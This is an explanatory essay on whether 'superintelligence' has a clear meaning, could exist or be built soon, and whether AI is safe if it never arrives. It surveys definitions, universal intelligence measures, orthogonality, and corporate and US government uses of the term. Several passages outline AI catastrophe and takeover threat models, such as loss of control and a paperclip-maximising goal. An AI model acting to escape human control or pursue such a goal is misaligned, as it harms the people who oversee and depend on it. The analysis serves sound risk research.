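# Whether superintelligence is possible, and whether AI is safe if it is never built

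## The claims in dispute

A superintelligence is an artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive tasks that matter. Nobody has built one yet. Some people think the idea is confused, and others think that no machine could ever reach that level or that building one would take centuries. Still others expect the first superintelligence within a few years. Many of the doubters conclude that AI needs no special concern, reasoning that a superintelligence can't cause harm if nobody builds it.

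Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar than superintelligence. It means AI that roughly matches humans across the full range of cognitive tasks. Both terms imply breadth, so a program that beats every chess grandmaster but can do nothing else is neither. In November 2026 a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which the philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes as perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Even a system that contributes to such a proof falls short of superintelligence if skilled people outdo it at much other work. A looser term, general-purpose AI, involves no comparison with people. The *International AI safety report 2025* (Australian Department of Industry, 2025) uses it for systems that can do many tasks, like writing, coding,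 translating or generating images.

Most of the present argument concerns large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. With further training, the models can answer questions, write computer code and work through problems. An AI agent is a language model inside software that lets it take actions, such as running a program or opening a web page, and use the results to continue until a task is done. AI also includes other kinds of systems. The computer scientist Cal Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, points out that the systems that beat people at games, study proteins and drive cars have very little to do with language models. Doubts about what language models can become therefore do not necessarily apply to AI as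 a whole.

### From Good's machine to the laboratories' plans

The idea of superintelligence is about as old as the electronic computer. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that machine thinking, once started, would probably "not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) quotes the passage in a timeline of early arguments.

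In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the mathematician Irving John Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", a definition writers still quote. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good expected such a machine to design better ones and set off an "intelligence explosion". He was hopeful about the prospect, and a passage in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* has him saying that human survival depends on building the machine early. He also thought that its designers would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought or both, and he devoted part of the paper to a theory of how groups of brain cells embody memory and meaning. Developers have since built large language models without a settled theory of that kind.

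The idea then spread slowly. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) cites a 1961 warning from Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, that AI could have catastrophic outcomes. In a 1993 keynote speech to NASA, Vernor Vinge combined Good's argument with John von Neumann's notion of a technological "singularity" and predicted the onset of superhuman intelligence. In 2005 Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity is Near* brought the subject to a wide readership, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded an institute at Oxford whose flagship topic was the future impact of superintelligence.

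Most of the later debate starts from the definition in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014): an intellect that "greatly exceeds" human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". Good compared the machine with the cleverest individual and allowed no exceptions. Bostrom's "virtually" allows some, which is necessary because people already reach the ceiling on certain tasks. A careful person never loses at tic-tac-toe, and no intellect could do better. Bostrom doesn't quantify "greatly". Neither definition mentions consciousness, so a machine with no inner experience could qualify.

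Bostrom also distinguished three forms that superintelligence might take:

- A speed superintelligence can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster, as Pablo, in *Speed superintelligence*, summarises the definition. A system that reasoned like a good engineer at a thousand times the pace would get through a year of thinking in under nine hours.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many general domains, vastly outstrips that of any existing cognitive system. Companies and academic fields are modest collective intelligences already. A million copies of a capable AI researcher, sharing their notes, might make a superintelligent one.
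- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and, in the words of Pablo and Leo, in *Quality superintelligence*, "qualitatively much more intelligent". The usual comparison is with other animals. Extra time, or extra chimpanzees, would not produce a proof of Pythagoras's theorem, and a quality superintelligence would have a similar advantage over people on some problems.

According to the chapter summary in *Superintelligence 5*, a collective superintelligence is especially good at tasks its members can split up and do in parallel, whereas a quality superintelligence can do tasks that humans in practice cannot do at all. Bostrom thought that any form of superintelligence could eventually lead to the others, so that in the long run all of them could accomplish the same things. Distinguishing the forms is useful for reading sceptics, because someone who finds "qualitatively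 smarter than Einstein" obscure may easily imagine a good engineer thinking a thousand times faster.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", anticipate superintelligence, and ask for limits on how capable it becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the two men would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. They want laboratories to agree on capability thresholds and to cross each one only after showing that their safeguards are sufficient. They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, but do not propose a figure for the first threshold.

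Newport describes a similar preoccupation at Anthropic, where several employees said publicly in September 2026 that the types of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. Newport thinks they are sincere but badly wrong about what they can build. The term "superintelligence" is now used in government too. According to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, Altman told his staff about three proposals for developing AI safely just as the Trump administration was setting up its first system for policing "superintelligence" developers.

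Political writing also uses the word more broadly. *Super Intelligence Doomers Want to Control a Monster That Doesn't Exist* (Welborn, 2026) reposts part of a column by the commentator Jordan Schachtel, who uses "increasingly capable SI models" to mean models that companies are developing now. If "super intelligence" is a name for current AI, it already exists and its possibility is not in dispute. The dispute is over systems of the kind Good and Bostrom defined.

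### Four questions

People who argue about superintelligence often treat four separate questions as one: whether the word has a clear meaning, whether such a system could exist, whether people could build it, and whether they will do so soon.

Different evidence bears on each claim. Whether the word "superintelligence" is clear depends on what "more intelligent" means when a system may be strong in one mental ability and weak in another. Whether such a system could exist is a question for physics, logic and the philosophy of mind. Whether people could build one also depends on how hard the research is and on how much money, data, computing power and talent they can bring to it. Estimates of when one might be built rely on trends and forecasts, and in current debate "soon" usually means within a few years.

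The third question also depends partly on choice. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne examine ways humanity might survive AI. In two of them, AI never becomes extremely powerful, either because the science proves too hard (a technical plateau) or because humanity bans the research (a cultural plateau). Nobody builds a superintelligence in either case, but only the technical plateau reveals anything about what people are able to build.

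Anyone who expects superintelligence soon must also hold that people can build it, that it can exist, and that the word means something definite enough to expect. But a "no" to a later question leaves the earlier ones open, so someone can consistently think that superintelligence is possible and centuries away. The table shows the main combinations.

| Position | Clear meaning? | Could it exist? | Could people build it? | Soon? |
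|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word is too confused to use | No | No definite question | No definite question | No definite question |
| No machine could be superintelligent | Yes | No | No | No |
| Possible, but beyond human engineering | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Possible, but centuries away | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| People could build it and will choose not to | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A few years away | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

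Few people are certain of their answers, but their degrees of belief should still be consistent. Someone who sees an even chance that people could ever build a superintelligence cannot consistently see a better than even chance that they will do so within five years. However, someone can be almost sure that superintelligence is possible and still give it a one per cent chance of arriving this decade.

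Most of these positions had defenders in 2025 and 2026, though some of the clearest statements are older:

- The word is unclear: *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an essay from 2018, contains the charge that Bostrom used three different conceptions of intelligence. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, has a different complaint, that technology leaders push a story in which superintelligence is inevitable and only they can make it safe.
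- No machine could be superintelligent: a reader commenting on Newport's essay argued this from theorems about the limits of proof and computation.
- Nobody knows how to build one, or whether it is possible: Newport holds this view, and adds that enlarging language models will not be nearly enough.
- It is centuries away: Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, list this among the frequent arguments against work on AI safety, though they reject it themselves.
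- It is possible, but the approach will be slower and more uneven than enthusiasts expect: Williams leans this way, and counts the psychologist Steven Pinker, Séb Krier and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan among the "responsible sceptics".
- It is a few years away: Williams attributes this view to many people who work on AI and AI safety, and cites the scenario "AI 2027", whose lead author is Daniel Kokotajlo.

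These positions can be closer than they look. The commenter who called superintelligent machines impossible "by any definition" accepted that there might be machines that make fewer mistakes than humans in most or all domains and outperform them in most economically valuable work, but he preferred to call that AGI. Part of his disagreement with the laboratories is therefore about which machines to call superintelligent, rather than what machines can do.

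Williams's scepticism is also narrow. He doubts three forecasts taken together: that within a few years AI will automate most of the work of building better AI, that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than the most capable humans, and that the world will change radically very shortly afterwards. He does not think human abilities rest on some mysterious mechanism that machines could never copy. He thinks the forecasters are right about the direction of change and probably wrong about its speed and scale, and he says that none of the sceptical arguments he knows of is conclusive.

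### From "never" to "safe"

People who answer "no" to one of the four questions often go on to claim that nobody will build superintelligence, so there is nothing to fear. The reasoning is sound for catastrophes caused by superintelligence itself. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) breaks such a catastrophe down into conditions that must all hold: superintelligence has to be possible, somebody has to create an AI capable of starting the process that leads to it, the resulting AI has to gain a decisive advantage over humanity, and its actions have to be unsafe.

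The argument that AI is safe if superintelligence is never built draws a conclusion about all AI from a premise about one kind. A central theme of *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) is that AI need not be superintelligent, general, or even human-level to threaten humanity's existence. Newport doesn't expect a threat that grave, but he also rejects the argument. He calls superintelligence a fairy tale, but in the same essay he blames the pursuit of it for reckless experiments and real cyberattacks, and he wants outside intervention. Even Schachtel, who mocks the "doomers" for fearing an uncontrollable monster, accepts that developers must test, monitor, and at times restrict AI. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, likewise distinguishes AI safety from AI doom.

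If nobody ever builds superintelligence, the reason also matters. Altman and Brockman say they would give it up rather than lose control of it. If every laboratory made that choice and kept to it, the prediction that nobody will build superintelligence would come true because people had taken the danger seriously. It would be odd to cite that outcome as proof that they didn't need to take it seriously.

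## Whether "more intelligent than any human" has a clear meaning

Some critics think the debate about building superintelligence never gets started, because "more intelligent than any human" doesn't describe anything definite. The technology writer Kevin Kelly made a well-known version of this case in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017), where he calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept. His argument has three premises, although he leaves the last one unstated:

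1. Intelligence consists of many separate abilities.
2. Those abilities do not add up to a single quantity.
3. One mind can be more intelligent than another only by having more of such a quantity.

If all three are true, nobody can say what it would take for a machine to be smarter than people.

Kelly challenges readers to rank eight animals, including a parrot, an octopus, a squirrel and a gorilla, by intelligence. He says science has no such ranking, only separate measures for different kinds of thinking. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do, but it does poorly at other kinds of thinking. Machines' abilities are even more uneven, since a pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than any mathematician but can do nothing else.

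Psychologists have long disagreed about whether human intelligence is one thing or many. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) surveys the main theories. Thurstone identified seven primary mental abilities, and Guilford identified 120 categories. Spearman, however, observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and he called the shared factor *g*, for general intelligence. A popular compromise puts *g* at the top of a hierarchy, with more specialised abilities below it.

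A single scale may therefore capture something real about people. But the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) notes in *The Singularity* that abilities which go together in humans need not go together in machines. For example, language models can now score above the human average on IQ tests, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that this doesn't establish human-level general intelligence. They say that skill at such puzzles is at best correlated with a wider set of abilities in one species, humans.

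Kelly's first two premises are therefore plausible for machines. The unstated premise, that comparison requires a single scale, is much weaker, because people often compare things without one. If one hotel is cheaper, quieter and closer to the station than another, a traveller can tell that it is better on those three counts without deciding how much extra distance a quieter room is worth.

Chalmers also found a way to do without the word "intelligence" when asking whether Good's intelligence explosion could happen. His argument uses two abilities, which he calls G and H. G is an ability, such as programming, that people can compare between systems and that helps its possessors build machines with more of it. H is an ability people care about that rises to any given level once G is high enough. Whether G and H are linked this way is a factual question for each H, and Chalmers finds the link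 easier to believe for scientific ability than for happiness. Someone worried about machines that program better than every programmer can therefore state the worry without calling the machines intelligent. This doesn't give "superintelligence" a meaning, though, because a machine could be a superb programmer and poor at much else.

### Better at everything

The scores in this table are invented to make the definitions easier to compare. Each "best human" score belongs to the best person at that task, so the column may describe up to five people. The last column gives scores for a hypothetical machine.

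| Task | Calculator | Chess engine | Language model of 2026 | Best human | Hypothetical machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100 | 0 | 95 | 60 | 100 |
| Chess | 0 | 100 | 50 | 80 | 95 |
| Proving theorems | 0 | 0 | 95 | 85 | 98 |
| Writing software | 0 | 0 | 95 | 80 | 98 |
| Running a year-long project | 0 | 0 | 30 | 85 | 95 |

The loosest definition counts a machine as superintelligent if it beats people in at least one task. *Superintelligence is coming soon*, on the website AI Myths, points out that a basic calculator and a drug-sniffing dog would then both qualify.

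A stricter definition requires the machine to do at least as well as the best human at every task, and better at one or more. Economists and mathematicians call this dominance. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) applies the same idea to changes within one system. For him, making an agent more intelligent means improving it on some dimensions without making it worse on any. In the table, the hypothetical machine dominates the best humans. The language model doesn't, because the best humans are better at chess and at running a project, but they don't dominate it either.

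Dominance gives only a partial order, meaning that it leaves many pairs unranked. These would probably include most pairs of Kelly's animals, for the reasons he gives. But dominance can still rank some pairs, and to call a machine superintelligent, we only need to rank it above people, not above other machines. Kelly objects that a general-purpose mind cannot outperform specialised ones, because every design involves trade-offs. The hypothetical machine fits that rule, because it loses to the chess engine at chess even though it beats every human.

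This definition depends on which tasks are on the list, and a list of every possible task would be useless. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that no agent dominates any other across all the tasks that a computer program could set. Suppose two agents behave identically until one presses "left" and the other presses "right". A programmer can write a game that gives full marks forever to whoever pressed "left" at that moment and nothing to anyone else, and a second game that does the opposite, so each agent wins one game. People wouldn't care about losing such a game, so definitions of superintelligence mention domains "of interest" or tasks that matter. Supporters of the definition therefore have to defend their list of tasks, though they don't need a formula for weighing one task against another.

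A single exception is also enough to rule out strict dominance. Bostrom's "virtually all" is looser but doesn't specify how many exceptions are too many, so there will be borderline cases. That makes "superintelligence" vague in the way that "tall" and "rich" are, and such words still have clear cases on either side.

### One score for all abilities

Another approach is to find the common scale that Kelly says is missing. He grants that researchers might discover a universal measure of intelligence one day. The best-known attempt was already ten years old when he wrote. Legg and Hutter collected definitions by psychologists and condensed them into one sentence: intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned the sentence into a formula:

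$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action in light of everything that has happened so far.
- $\mu$ is an environment, such as a game or a puzzle, which responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards.
- $E$ is the set of all environments whose behaviour a computer program could describe and whose rewards never total more than 1.
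- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen "reference machine".
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the sum of the weighted rewards, is the agent's universal intelligence.

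The set contains infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the evidence is preferable. IQ tests rely on it too. Someone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 is supposed to answer 10, although a longer formula fits the same four numbers and continues with 58.

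An agent's score depends heavily on the weights. Suppose there were only two environments, one with a complexity of 3 bits and the other of 10, so that their weights were 1/8 and 1/1,024. An agent that earned half the possible reward in the simple environment and none in the complex one would score 64 times as much as an agent that earned all the reward in the complex environment and none in the simple one. For a similar reason, Legg and Hutter expect IBM's chess computer Deep Blue to score very low. They rank it below an elementary learning program that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward and usually repeats them.

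The formula has no adjustable setting for how much people value chess or conversation, and it applies to any agent. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment it might be in and acts to maximise its expected reward. The formula gives "more intelligent" a precise meaning, but Legg and Hutter don't work out a human score, so it doesn't establish where the human level is. They note that much of the human brain is specialised for processing the human senses, and they wonder whether people would score much higher than some existing learning algorithms.

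No one can calculate the score exactly either, because no program can find the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition is different from a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, but in practice they can only check for a large number of particular patterns. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness set out to build a practical test based on the definition, and acknowledge that this isn't straightforward.

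The choice of reference machine is a more serious difficulty. A program's length depends on the language it is written in, just as a recipe is shorter in a language that has a word for "béchamel". Switching machines changes every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, and Legg and Hutter expected that number to be small for reasonable machines. But the weights are powers of two, so a 20-bit difference multiplies or divides an environment's weight by about a million.

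Leike and Hutter showed how much a score on the measure, which Hutter had helped devise, depends on the choice of reference machine. They constructed a machine that gives most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a chosen rule, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. Any rule a computer can follow, even "do nothing", can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on a suitable machine of this sort. AIXI, the supposed ideal, can score close to zero on another. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

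They also say that people should regard the machines in these proofs as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory test of naturalness. One attempt was to rank machines by how easily each can simulate the others, but no stable ranking exists. Requiring the machine to be easy to simulate on some standard machine leaves open which machine should be the standard.

Others object to favouring simplicity at all. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet performance in the few below that level almost completely determines an agent's score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for measuring it.

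Ordinary averages have the same weakness on a smaller scale. If the five invented tasks count equally, the best humans average 78 and the language model 73. If theorems and software count three times as much as the rest, the language model leads by 83 to 80. If arithmetic has 99 per cent of the weight, the calculator easily beats the humans. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make this point about any overall score. They say that if someone's Model X gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, there will always be an equally plausible Model Y that gives a very different figure.

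That is a good reason to distrust the figure, but the choice of model doesn't always affect the ranking. The hypothetical machine beats the best humans at all five tasks, so it has the higher average whatever the weights, as long as none is negative and at least one is positive. The weights can change the ranking only when each side wins at some tasks. Today's language models beat the best humans at some tasks and lose to them at others, which helps to explain why people who agree about what the models can do still argue about how intelligent they are.

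### The same thoughts, faster

Cappelen and colleagues raise the worry that improvements in separate abilities may not "add up" to greater intelligence, and then mention Bostrom's speed superintelligence as an answer. It has the same abilities as a human but works faster, so comparing it with a human doesn't require weighing one ability against another. Kelly himself lists a faster human mind among those that would exceed ours in some way, and he calls it the easiest AI mind to imagine.

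When tasks have deadlines, speed is a form of dominance. A person who could fit a year of thought into an afternoon could do anything they could do at normal speed, and would usually finish far more. But the advantage would vary by task. Kelly points out that cells grow at their own pace and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

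Chalmers doesn't count extra speed alone as extra intelligence, whereas Bostrom accepts it as one form of superintelligence. This is a choice about how to use the word, and the description of a faster thinker is clear either way. But the description doesn't help much in classifying a language model, because a language model isn't a sped-up copy of any person.

The next table applies each definition to the invented scores. "Yes" means the system outperforms the best humans, even slightly.

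| Definition | Calculator | Chess engine | Language model of 2026 | Hypothetical machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than people at something | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| At least as good at every task, and better at one | No | No | No | Yes |
| Higher average, all tasks equal | No | No | No | Yes |
| Higher average, theorems and software counted three times | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Higher average, 99 per cent of the weight on arithmetic | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
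| Human thoughts at much higher speed | No | No | No | No |

The definitions conflict most when applied to the language model. They all give the same answer for the hypothetical machine, except the speed definition, which is about a different kind of machine.

A superintelligence must also be *greatly* better than people, and judging that takes a scale, because a ranking shows who is ahead but not by how much. Suppose a machine gets 95 per cent of the questions right on a test and the best human gets 80. The machine's score is about a fifth higher, but it makes only a quarter as many mistakes, and the results give no reason to prefer one comparison over the other. Chalmers requires a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse, which conveys the idea but doesn't provide a unit of measurement. He admits that if his argument for runaway progress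 works on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one, so he restricts it to scales that match people's intuitions reasonably well.

Claims about growth face the same difficulty. Anyone who predicts that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate must first say which quantity is growing, as *Against the singularity hypothesis* requires, because a ranking alone has no rate of growth. Claiming that a machine could outdo people at everything that matters requires much less measurement than claiming that its intelligence will explode. On particular tasks, we can describe the machine's margin concretely by how much sooner it finishes, how often it wins, or which problems it solves that no person can.

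### Supersized machines

On 1 April 2017, Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues published *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, a parody of arguments against superintelligence. It offers seven proofs that no machine could ever be larger than a human. One of them copies the single-scale objection. "Human-level largeness", they write, might refer to height, volume, weight, or perhaps the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height. They add that there are infinitely many such measures, that people who predict supersized machines haven't chosen one, and that any future machine will surely be larger than humans by some measures and smaller by others. In a footnote, they concede that lamp posts already exceed human size "in narrow dimensions".

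If the joke argument worked, nobody could say that an airliner is larger than a person. An airliner is obviously larger, because it is taller, wider, longer and heavier, so the choice of measure doesn't matter. It is a mistake to infer that no overall comparison can succeed just because there are many measures. Kelly makes the same mistake in an unstated premise.

The parody does not show that intelligence is like size, though. Size has a few usual measures that are easy to take, and they tend to rise together, because a thing that is longer, wider and taller than another is normally heavier too. Mental abilities are far more numerous, and people disagree about how to list them. Chalmers considers it an open question how far they rise together in machines. Everyone has also seen an object larger than a person, but nobody has seen a machine that outdoes people at every mental task that matters.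 The parody therefore refutes the claim that such a machine is inconceivable, but leaves open whether anyone could build it.

Kelly makes his own physical comparison, using strength and skill instead of size. He writes that two centuries after the industrial revolution, machines as a class can beat any individual's physical achievements, but no single machine can beat an average human at everything that person does. He expects the same of AI, with many systems that each exceed people in many dimensions and none that does everything better. This prediction is reasonable and may be right, but Kelly could not make it unless he understood what it would mean for one machine to do everything better. His reasons for doubting that superintelligence will exist are stronger than his reasons for calling it meaningless. He acknowledges that he could be wrong, and that the chance of some kind of AI singularity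 is greater than zero.

### Strange intelligence and better equipment

Chilson and Schwitzgebel give the most developed recent version of the objection. They call minds that work like ours "familiar intelligence" and expect AI to be "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman ability in some fields with subhuman ability in others, and sometimes mixes brilliant insights with bizarre mistakes in the same field. One of their examples is image-recognition software, which can work well under a huge range of conditions and then fail when someone alters a picture in a way no human eye can detect. Critics take such failures as proof that the software understands nothing, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare them to optical illusions, which fool people without showing that people lack general intelligence.

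They argue that neither a ridiculous error on one task nor a high score on one test is enough to prove whether a system has broad ability. They want to abandon the usual progression from narrow AI to AGI to superintelligence, which treats the human pattern of strengths as a natural stage. Humans, they point out, cannot detect electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads.

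This is a persuasive criticism of the ladder. An AI could be far ahead of people in most fields and still fail at things that children find easy, without ever resembling a human. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on, warns that people who wait for humanlike AI as a sign that superintelligence is coming might be caught off guard.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument is less persuasive against the idea of superintelligence. They say that a lopsided system is much likelier than one that outperforms people at virtually all intellectual tasks, but this forecast presupposes that both descriptions make sense. They also expect people to keep some advantages for as long as human and artificial minds have different designs. Different designs are a good reason to expect different strengths, but a machine's abilities can be uneven and still all exceed the human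 level. The hypothetical machine that scores 100 at arithmetic and 95 at chess is weaker at chess than at arithmetic, but it still beats people at both. Whether real systems will keep weaknesses that help people depends on how far developers can improve those systems, not on what "superintelligence" means.

Another recent objection is that "super" describes a machine's equipment, not its intelligence. Faster hardware, more memory and instant sharing of knowledge between copies would let a machine do more, but on this view it would still perform the same basic mental operations as a person. Kelly instead predicts that engineers will invent new modes of thought found nowhere in biology. Although these predictions conflict, each leads its supporters to reject the phrase "smarter than humans".

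The equipment view might count against what Bostrom calls quality superintelligence, if that has to involve some new kind of thinking. It doesn't count against his general definition, which is about performance, however the machine achieves it. Chalmers likewise measures intelligence by behaviour for the purposes of his argument. If a machine with ordinary thoughts and extraordinary equipment designs better medicines, writes better software and plans better campaigns than any person, its rivals are at a disadvantage whether or not it counts as smarter.

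### Two senses of "intelligent"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept that "intelligence" has clear enough meanings but claim that the usual argument for catastrophe switches between two of them. In their reconstruction, the argument has two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control. The second, the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so a brilliant machine could have making paperclips as its only goal. The conclusion is that superintelligence threatens humanity's existence.

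In "Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality: Can We Have It Both Ways?", Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon say that the claim about losing control of AI relies on *general* intelligence, meaning a greater degree of the kind humans have, whereas the orthogonality thesis relies on *instrumental* intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given end. They then try to use one sense throughout. A generally intelligent machine should be able to reflect on its goals, as people do, and might decide that making paperclips doesn't justify killing people. If the machine has only instrumental intelligence, it might never become dangerous. AlphaZero plays board games at a superhuman level, for example, and they ask how such a program could ever act beyond its 8-by-8 board and threaten anyone.

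Häggström replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both claims. He agrees that a superintelligent paperclip maker could reflect on its goal, but asks what standard it would use to judge the alternatives. If it considered devoting itself to ecosystems instead, its goal would still be paperclips, so it would judge each option by how many paperclips it leads to, and would normally keep the goal it has. It might switch in special circumstances, for example if a more powerful AI threatened to destroy every paperclip unless it did, but it would still be switching for the sake of paperclips.

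He also says the machine could think ethical thoughts. It could consider the statement that killing everyone is bad, all else being equal, and reject it, because by its own standard "bad" means "fewer paperclips". Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to accept some statements, such as that the moon is made of green cheese.

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "general", which can mean breadth across many kinds of task or a readiness to reconsider one's goals. AlphaZero lacks breadth. Legg and Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which is both instrumental and broad, and a machine that scored well by that standard could do more than play board games. Müller and Cannon mention this possibility themselves. If the claim about losing control requires only breadth, the charge that the argument changes the meaning of "intelligence"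 fails.

It is still unclear whether a machine with broad abilities would come to care about morality. Häggström admits that his reply may fail if moral realism is true, meaning that there are moral facts independent of anyone's goals. A sufficiently intelligent machine might then discover those facts and act on them. He does not settle this, and he still thinks the argument for catastrophe is worth taking seriously. Müller and Cannon reject that argument, but they do not conclude that AI is safe. They write that instrumental AI could still do very significant damage if people design it or use it badly.

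## Whether superintelligence can serve as a goal

A word can be clear enough to discuss but too vague to serve as a goal. Most people know roughly what a healthy economy is, but a finance minister trying to create one has to choose figures for jobs and prices, or nobody will be able to tell whether the policy worked. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft all want to build something they call superintelligence, and some legislators want to write rules about it, so they need a more precise definition than people who only want to discuss it.

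A usable goal needs three things:

- A stated target: what the system must be able to do, and how well compared with whom.
- A test that someone other than the developer could run, and that a system could fail.
- A way to tell progress from drift. Some measurement should rise as a laboratory gets closer to the target and stay flat when the laboratory is only getting better at something else, such as selling subscriptions.

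### How companies use the word

In an April 2026 policy document, quoted in Cyber Daily's *OpenAI ponders the risks created by AI* (2026), OpenAI described superintelligence as AI that can outperform "the smartest humans" even when they have AI to help them. The definition doesn't list any tasks or specify which AI those people would use. Suppose the system scores 90 on a test. An expert using last year's AI might score only 80. An expert using the same system could score 90 by copying its answers, so the system could outperform her only if she made those answers worse.

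OpenAI has also described superintelligence as more intelligent than all humans put together, which is much harder to achieve than beating the smartest individuals (Fortune, 2024). Fortune also pointed out that OpenAI's five-level scale of progress, which ends with AI that can do the work of an organisation, did not show where AGI or superintelligence would fall. In *AI progress and recommendations*, OpenAI says that its systems can outperform the smartest humans in some of the hardest intellectual competitions but remain "spikey". Without a list of tasks, nobody can say how many such competitions a superintelligence would have to win.

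Constantin reported that Altman and Brockman proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a gauge. It would at least give laboratories a number to track. But in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (2022), Shlegeris and colleagues found that people predicted text less well than even fairly small models of the time. By this measure, machines overtook people before the machines could hold a sensible conversation.

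In a July 2025 letter called *Personal Superintelligence*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said his company's aim was for everyone to have a superintelligence that "helps you achieve your goals". This describes what a product does for a customer and sets no level of ability, since even a calendar helps people achieve their goals. Sales and user ratings could rise for years without the system getting any better at physics. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, seems to use the word for a level of ability. In *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, Giella (2026) quotes his warning that it is hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". However, nobody has a scale on which to measure "1000x smarter".

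Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, announced in November 2025 that it was working towards "humanist superintelligence", which he defined as "incredibly advanced AI capabilities that always work for, in service of, people". Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, observe that this changes the question from whether companies can build such systems to which advanced capabilities society can tolerate and govern. That is a sensible question, but no one can test whether a system is "incredibly advanced", and no finite number of tests could confirm that it "always" works for people.

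Microsoft's narrower aim of "medical superintelligence" works better as a goal because progress towards it can be measured. In 2025 the company reported that a system it presented as a step towards this aim had correctly diagnosed about 85 per cent of a set of difficult published cases, against about 20 per cent for experienced doctors. The doctors were at a disadvantage because they had to work without colleagues or reference books, but a hospital could repeat the test on fairer terms and see whether the next version improves. However, diagnosis is one field, and a system that excels only there is not a superintelligence, just as a chess engine is not.

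### The American government's definition

The United States government now calls all AI "Super Intelligence". President Trump's order of 29 September 2026 tells federal agencies to use that term instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the order takes its definition from an existing law. The definition includes spam filters, because it covers any machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for objectives people have set.

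This target is fairly clear and easy to test, and engineers met it decades ago. The White House's justification, which Giella quotes, is that today's technologies "far exceed what was envisioned" when the term "artificial intelligence" first came into use. That compares machines with what people expected in the 1950s, not with people themselves. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) gives the deadline as 28 November.

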